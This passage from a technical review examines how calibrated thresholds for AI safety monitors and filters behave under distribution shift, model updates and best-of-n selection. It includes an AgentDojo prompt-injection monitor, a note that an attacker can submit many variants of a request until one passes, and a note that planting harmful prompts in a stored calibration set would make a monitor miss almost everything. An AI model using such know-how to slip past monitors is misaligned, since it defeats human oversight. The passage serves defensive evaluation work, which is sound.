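The table may instead show the unsafe share, the proportion of manoeuvres inside the region that end in a collision. The paper's calibration data allow a rough check. For each classifier, Carlevaro and colleagues report J, the number of safe calibration samples inside the region. At rank 52, barring ties, exactly 51 unsafe calibration samples are also inside it, so the unsafe share in the calibration set is 51/(51 + J).

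The next table shows this comparison for support vector data description (SVDD), the classifier that encloses safe examples in a sphere. It groups settings with similar values of J.

| Limit ε | Safe samples in region (J) | Predicted joint probability | Implied unsafe share | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,395 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 3,032 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1% |
| 1% | 3,342 to 3,548 | 0.5% | 1.4% to 1.5% | 1% |
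| 5% | 678 | 2.5% | 7.0% | 6% |
| 5% | 763 | 2.5% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 5% | 876 to 889 | 2.5% | 5.4% to 5.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 463 | 5.0% | 9.9% | 11% |
| 10% | 485 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 508 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 9% to 10% |
| 10% | 528 to 529 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 9% |

The implied unsafe share is close to the reported rate in every row, while the joint probability is at most about half the reported rate. At each limit, the reported rate also tends to be higher when the region contains fewer safe samples. This is expected of an unsafe share, because fewer safe samples make its denominator smaller. It is also evidence against the table showing miss rates, which don't depend on the number of safe samples in the region.

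The explanation works less well for the other two classifiers, especially logistic regression. For logistic regression at a limit of 5%, the implied unsafe share is between 5.1% and 5.4%, but eight of the nine reported rates are 2% or 3% and one is zero. At a limit of 1%, the implied share is 0.9% and every reported rate is 2%. Chance variation between the calibration and test sets is too small to account for most of these gaps. The unsafe share is the best simple explanation of the table as a whole, but settling the question would require the original data or code.

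If the explanation is right, the theorem's bound held. At a limit of 5%, a typical SVDD region contained about 45% of the calibration samples, so an unsafe share of 5.4% corresponds to a joint probability of 2.5%. Carlevaro and colleagues cite the 2023 paper in their 2024 follow-up, but no corrected version of the table seems to have appeared.

### The cost in refused safe actions

Mootz and colleagues calibrated on unsafe actions and measured how many safe ones their filters refused. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The filter checks each proposed action, a series of five pushes, and brakes the ball if the action looks too risky. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows.

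Higher scores indicate more suspicious actions, so Mootz and colleagues set the threshold using the lowest scores among the unsafe actions. The calibration set had 598 unsafe actions, each from a separate episode. For a marginal miss-rate limit of 2%, they used the 11th-lowest score, which gives an average miss rate of 11/599, or 1.8%.

The tests compared three filters that represent the scene differently. The first uses the planner's representation, which comes from a neural network trained to predict what will happen next. For the second, that network was also trained on safety labels. The third uses a separate encoder network trained only on safety labels.

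| Filter | Unsafe actions accepted | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's representation | 1.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Representation trained on both tasks | 2.1% | 32% | 12% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 16% | 3% |

All three miss rates are close to 2%, as the theorem predicts, and the two above the limit are within two standard errors of it. But the first two filters refused about twice as many safe actions as the third.

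The last column shows that the first filter accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe only because of the block, which an average over all unsafe actions can hide. To find out why, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, because its representation had lost almost all information about the block. The third filter refused the action in the unsafe scene and accepted it in the safe one in 86% of pairs.

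The filters refused more safe actions under stricter limits. At a limit of 0.2%, which uses only the lowest unsafe score, they refused 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions. At a limit of 20%, all three refused about 4%, so the better representation no longer helped.

A high-confidence guarantee would also have meant refusing more safe actions. At rank 11, the true miss rate is above 2% for about 35% of calibration sets. To be 95% confident that it is at most 2%, the engineer would have to use the seventh-lowest score as the threshold. That score lies between the thresholds for marginal limits of 1% and 2%, at which the third filter refused 20% and 16% of safe actions, respectively.

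Mootz and colleagues then let the planner steer the ball with each filter in place. Without a filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended with the ball touching a wall or the block. With the first filter, contacts fell to 4% of episodes, but the planner reached only 39% of the goals, mostly because the filter kept stopping it. With the third, it again reached 72% of the goals, and 7% of episodes ended in a contact. (In this experiment the third filter used a different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions in the earlier test.)

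## Tests where deployment differs from calibration

Every bound so far assumes that new inputs come from the same population as the calibration set. A random split of one dataset ensures this, but the assumption can fail in deployment, where users send new kinds of requests and developers replace the model that produces the score. The threshold stays the same, and its error rate can change without any sign in the calibration data.

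### Which error rates change

Each row of the table describes one change and assumes that everything else stays the same.

| Change | Joint probability | Miss rate | Unsafe share of accepted inputs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of safe input | unchanged | unchanged | can change | can change |
| New kinds of unsafe input | can change | can change | can change | unchanged |
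| A new model behind the score | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| A higher proportion of unsafe inputs | rises | unchanged | rises | unchanged |
| Unsafe inputs written to look safe | rises | rises | rises | unchanged |

The false-alarm rate depends only on safe inputs, so a new attack can't invalidate a guarantee on it. Similarly, a change in the safe inputs can't invalidate a guarantee on the miss rate. A new model can invalidate both guarantees because it can change the scores of both classes.

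### The AgentDojo mismatch

AgentDojo, one of Gao's four settings, tests agents that use software tools. An attacker hides an instruction in a tool's output. Just after the agent reads that output, a monitor uses the agent's activations to predict whether the agent will carry out the instruction. A high score marks the attempt as suspicious. As before, each case groups ten attempts and takes the highest score among the safe ones.

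The calibration set had 100 safe cases. For a 10% budget, the threshold was the fifth-largest score, which gives a 95% upper limit of 8.9% on the share of safe cases above it. In the test, 14 of 75 safe cases (18.7%) exceeded the threshold.

Because of chance variation in both samples, comparing 18.7% with 8.9% isn't a proper test. Gao therefore calculated how likely 14 or more exceedances would be if all 175 scores were independent draws from one distribution. The number of exceedances would then follow a beta-binomial distribution with a mean of 75 · 5/101, or 3.7, and a standard deviation of 2.5. Counting gives the probability of 14 or more:

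1. Pool the 100 calibration scores and the 75 test scores, and rank them. If nothing has changed, every order is equally likely.
2. At least 14 test scores lie above the fifth-largest calibration score exactly when at most four of the top 18 pooled scores come from the calibration set.
3. The probability of this is the sum of C(100, j) · C(75, 18 − j) / C(175, 18) over j from 0 to 4, which is about 0.0017.

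On average, about ten of the top 18 scores would come from the calibration set. Gao reports 18 false-alarm rates across the three settings with finite thresholds, and the chance that at least one of these rates would be this extreme by luck is at most about 3%.

The check doesn't show which assumption failed. Gao attributes the result to a mismatch between the calibration and test distributions, which used different user tasks. Dependence between cases may also have contributed, because several cases can share a user task. The number of attempts seems to matter too. The text-only and joint monitors had false-alarm rates between 9% and 13% after recalibration for one, three or five attempts per case, compared with 20% for ten attempts.

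At the 5% budget, the activation monitor raised no false alarms, so none of the 14 scores was above the second-largest calibration score, which set that threshold. This result is weak evidence about false alarms at a looser threshold.

### New kinds of input

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a guardrail based on text similarity on replies from two models, Luna and Sol. With the calibrated threshold, the guardrail flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies from each model. On another 192 legitimate replies per model, with new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 from Luna (7.8%) and 69 from Sol (35.9%). The 15 highest of Luna's 384 pooled scores therefore all came from the new replies. If the replies were independent and came from one population, the probability of that would be below 1 in 30,000. Replies built from the same template may be dependent, so the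 real probability could be higher. Calibration had also raised the threshold so far that the guardrail detected only one of Luna's 19 positive cases, down from 11.

The same problem can arise when developers calibrate on curated prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), warns that curated prompts can differ substantially from what real users send to a chatbot.

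*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trains a neural network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compares five scores for deciding when to accept the network's answer. Three of the scores use one signal each: the network's confidence, its entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over the classes), or the distance from an image's internal representation to the average for its predicted class. The other two combine these signals. A low score means the answer looks correct.

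Gogulapati fixed 21 candidate thresholds for each score before calibration and tested them with 250, 500 and 1,000 images. Across all scores and sample sizes this gave 315 rules, so the 95% Clopper–Pearson limits include a Bonferroni correction. With a 5% target and 1,000 calibration images, the entropy rule accepted 846 images, of which 15 had wrong answers. The upper limit on the error rate among accepted images was therefore 4.03%. On 10,000 test images, the rule accepted 85%, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong.

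Gogulapati tested the system only on clean images and warns against treating its name as evidence of robustness. The error rate among accepted images is therefore unknown when the images are corrupted or shifted.

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* tests a filter that accepts an image as real unless it looks AI-generated. The test images include fakes from three generators absent from calibration. With a 20% limit on errors among accepted images and δ = 10%, the error rate at the Clopper–Pearson threshold exceeded the limit in 6% of trials, compared with none under random splits.

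That 6% is an average over different choices of unseen generators, so it understates the risk for an operator who meets the hardest ones. In a separate run of 100 trials, the threshold never exceeded the limit when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators, but it exceeded the limit in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. In a simulation with larger differences between groups, calibrating on three groups and testing on three others led to overruns in 27% of trials at a 10% limit, while random splits of the same data led to none.

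A conservative threshold can keep the violation rate within its target after a moderate change in the data. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, took thresholds for detecting omissions that were set on one dataset and applied them to another. In 19 of 20 transfers the violation rate stayed within the 15% target, and in the other it was 15.5%. The rates had been well below the target on the original data, which left room for an increase. ShiftGuard has a similar margin, since its observed error rate could more than double before reaching 5%. But this margin is a by-product of correcting for 315 rules and was not chosen to match an expected change.

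### A new model behind an old threshold

A monitor that reads a model's activations depends on that model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, treated high scores as suspicious and set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model but kept the monitor and threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, with the largest increase from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one test it fell by at least half, making the monitor more permissive than intended.

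The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of safe and unsafe prompts stays the same, but many more safe prompts cross a fixed threshold. For normally distributed scores, an increase of 1.3 standard deviations raises a 1% false-alarm rate to 15%.

An operator who checks only the AUROC after an update will therefore miss most of these failures. In the first group of updates, Shire and Kim compared two checks across many layers of the models. A rule based on AUROC caught 2% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores of stored harmless prompts caught 92%.

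### Harder and easier benchmarks

Balaji tested whether a bound on the unsafe share (here, the share of accepted answers that are wrong) still holds on new tasks. A high score means an answer looks correct. He applied the scores and grid-certificate thresholds from the GSM8K maths problems, unchanged, to science, commonsense, multi-step yes/no and logic questions. The target was each model's error rate on GSM8K.

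Across 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 where the new benchmark was harder than the target, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The largest excess was 28 percentage points.

The certificates contributed little to the 27 successes, because accepting every answer would also have met the target. The median error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate among all answers, so the filters barely lowered the error rate.

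For OLMo-3-7B with the probe, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 23% on GSM8K to 62% on the logic questions, for two reasons that can be roughly separated. Wrong answers became more common, rising from 34% to 63% of all answers. This alone would have raised the error rate among accepted answers to about 50%, if the probe had separated right from wrong answers as well as before. The rest of the increase came from poorer separation, so correcting only for the new proportion of wrong answers would not have been enough.

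### Picking the best-scoring answer

A miss-rate bound applies to a randomly drawn unsafe input. Suppose the miss rate is 5% and an attacker writes 32 versions of a harmful request, each with an independent 5% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. The miss rate for a random version is still 5%, but the attacker succeeds if the version with the highest score passes.

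The same selection occurs without an attacker when a system generates several answers and keeps the one that scores best. Balaji calibrated thresholds on ordinary answers and applied them to the best-scoring of n answers. The table gives the error rate among accepted answers, divided by the target error rate, for the calibration sets that produced a certificate. The target was 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B.

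| Model and score | Certificate issued | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 14% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |

In three of the four rows, selection raised the error rate above the target. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers favours correct answers, but also wrong answers that happen to score well. For Qwen3-4B with the probe, the accuracy of the chosen answer peaked at n = 2 and was about three percentage points lower at n = 32.

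An audit that counted abstentions as successes would have missed the problem, because the observed error rate exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all trials, below the permitted 10%. That share was low because most calibration sets led to no certificate.

Calibrating on answers chosen by the same best-of-n rule restores the guarantee. But at n = 32, the system then accepted at most 0.5% of answers on average in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B with the probe, acceptance rose from 9% to 22% because selection had already reduced the error rate of all chosen answers to 12%, which is below the target. This method requires the operator to know the selection rule, and operators rarely know the rule an attacker uses.

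### The cost of allowing for a change

Several methods protect a threshold against a change between calibration and deployment. The table gives the smallest calibration set each one needs when ε = δ = 5% and the threshold is the largest score. Without any allowance for a change, the engineer needs 59 samples of the relevant class.

| Method | Extra assumption in this example | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
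| Recalibrate | the new samples represent future inputs | 59 new ones |
| Reweight | no input is more than four times as common as before | 239 |
| Allow for any change up to a set size | no event's probability rises by more than 3 percentage points | 149 |
| Allow for moving scores | no score rises by more than a known amount | 59, with a stricter threshold |
| Calibrate by group | every input belongs to one of 50 known groups | 135 per group, 6,750 in all |

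The assumption behind recalibration is the easiest to defend, but recalibrating can require many new labels. If 5% of the new stream is unsafe, an engineer has to label about 1,180 inputs to find 59 unsafe ones. After a change of model, the engineer can instead rescore stored samples that are already labelled. Shire and Kim reset their thresholds this way on harmless prompts, and in the first group of updates the average false-alarm rates returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

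They matched the 1% target directly. A guarantee with 95% confidence would require at least 299 stored prompts. The stored set also has to be secure. Its few highest scores determine the threshold, so anyone who can plant harmful prompts among them can make the monitor miss almost everything.

**Reweighting** reuses the old calibration data. Let v(x) be the ratio of input x's frequency in deployment to its frequency in calibration, and let B be an upper limit on v. An event with probability p in calibration has probability at most B · p in deployment, so the engineer can apply the binomial tail condition with ε/B in place of ε. For B = 4, this gives the 239 in the table.

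Another version keeps each calibration sample with probability v(x)/B. The remaining samples are independent draws from the deployment population, but there are only about n/B of them. Because the selection is random, two engineers with the same data can get different thresholds.

Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that both versions are wasteful when only a few inputs have a high ratio. Suppose a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of deployment, with no other differences. Then B is 21, as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. Pournaderi instead counts each calibration score v(x) times and lowers the permitted error by a margin for sampling error. For ε = 5%, the main term of this margin depends on the average ratio among the 5% of deployment inputs with the highest ratios. In this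 example, that average is only 5.2.

The weighted method needs a fairly large sample to be useful. At B = 4 and ε = δ = 5%, a margin calculated from B alone uses up the entire 5% allowance when there are fewer than about 1,100 samples, while the simpler rule works with 239.

All these versions require that the ratio is known and bounded and that the probability of a given input being unsafe has not changed. An input of a kind that never occurred in calibration has no finite ratio, so reweighting can't handle a new kind of attack. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) reweights a bound on the joint probability under the same kind of change, but its guarantee is only marginal.

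If only the proportion of unsafe inputs changes, say from 5% to 20%, each unsafe sample gets a weight of four. Limiting the joint probability to 1% in the new population then requires limiting it to 0.25% in the old one. At 95% confidence this takes 1,197 samples, more than the 1,000 in the earlier example. When the new proportions are estimated, *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) uses a confidence region for the weights and adds that region's chance of error to δ.

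**Worst-case bounds.** An engineer who can't describe the change may still be able to limit its size. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If the distance between calibration and deployment is at most r, no threshold's exceedance probability can rise by more than r, so the engineer applies the binomial tail condition with ε − r. *When Environments Shift* (2026) makes the same subtraction for a marginal guarantee in safe planning. If r is at least ε, no finite threshold qualifies. The AgentDojo result suggests that this is restrictive, since covering its increase from 8.9% to 18.7% would take an r of almost 10 percentage points, nearly the whole budget.

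*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead limits how far the scores can move. If moving each score by at most η could turn the old distribution into the new one, then adding η to the threshold preserves the high-confidence guarantee. This needs no extra samples, but the stricter threshold increases the other kind of error. The calibration data don't determine r or η, so the engineer has to justify them from past changes or knowledge of the system.

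**Calibration by group.** If the limit holds in every group, it also holds for any mixture of the groups, so the operator doesn't need to know the future mix. This holds only if the distribution within each group stays the same and the groups are fixed before calibration.

The number of accepted samples needed to certify a limit on the unsafe share depends heavily on how close the true rate is to that limit. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many are needed for an 80% chance of certifying a 10% limit at 95% confidence. If the true rate is 5%, one group needs 179 samples, while 50 groups need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407.

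With fewer samples, the filter may have to reject almost everything. In the simulation with six groups, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* also calculated a separate threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest. With a 10% limit, the share of trials that exceeded it fell from 27% to 1%, but the average share of inputs accepted fell from 62% to 2%. Even this threshold has no formal guarantee for a group absent from calibration.
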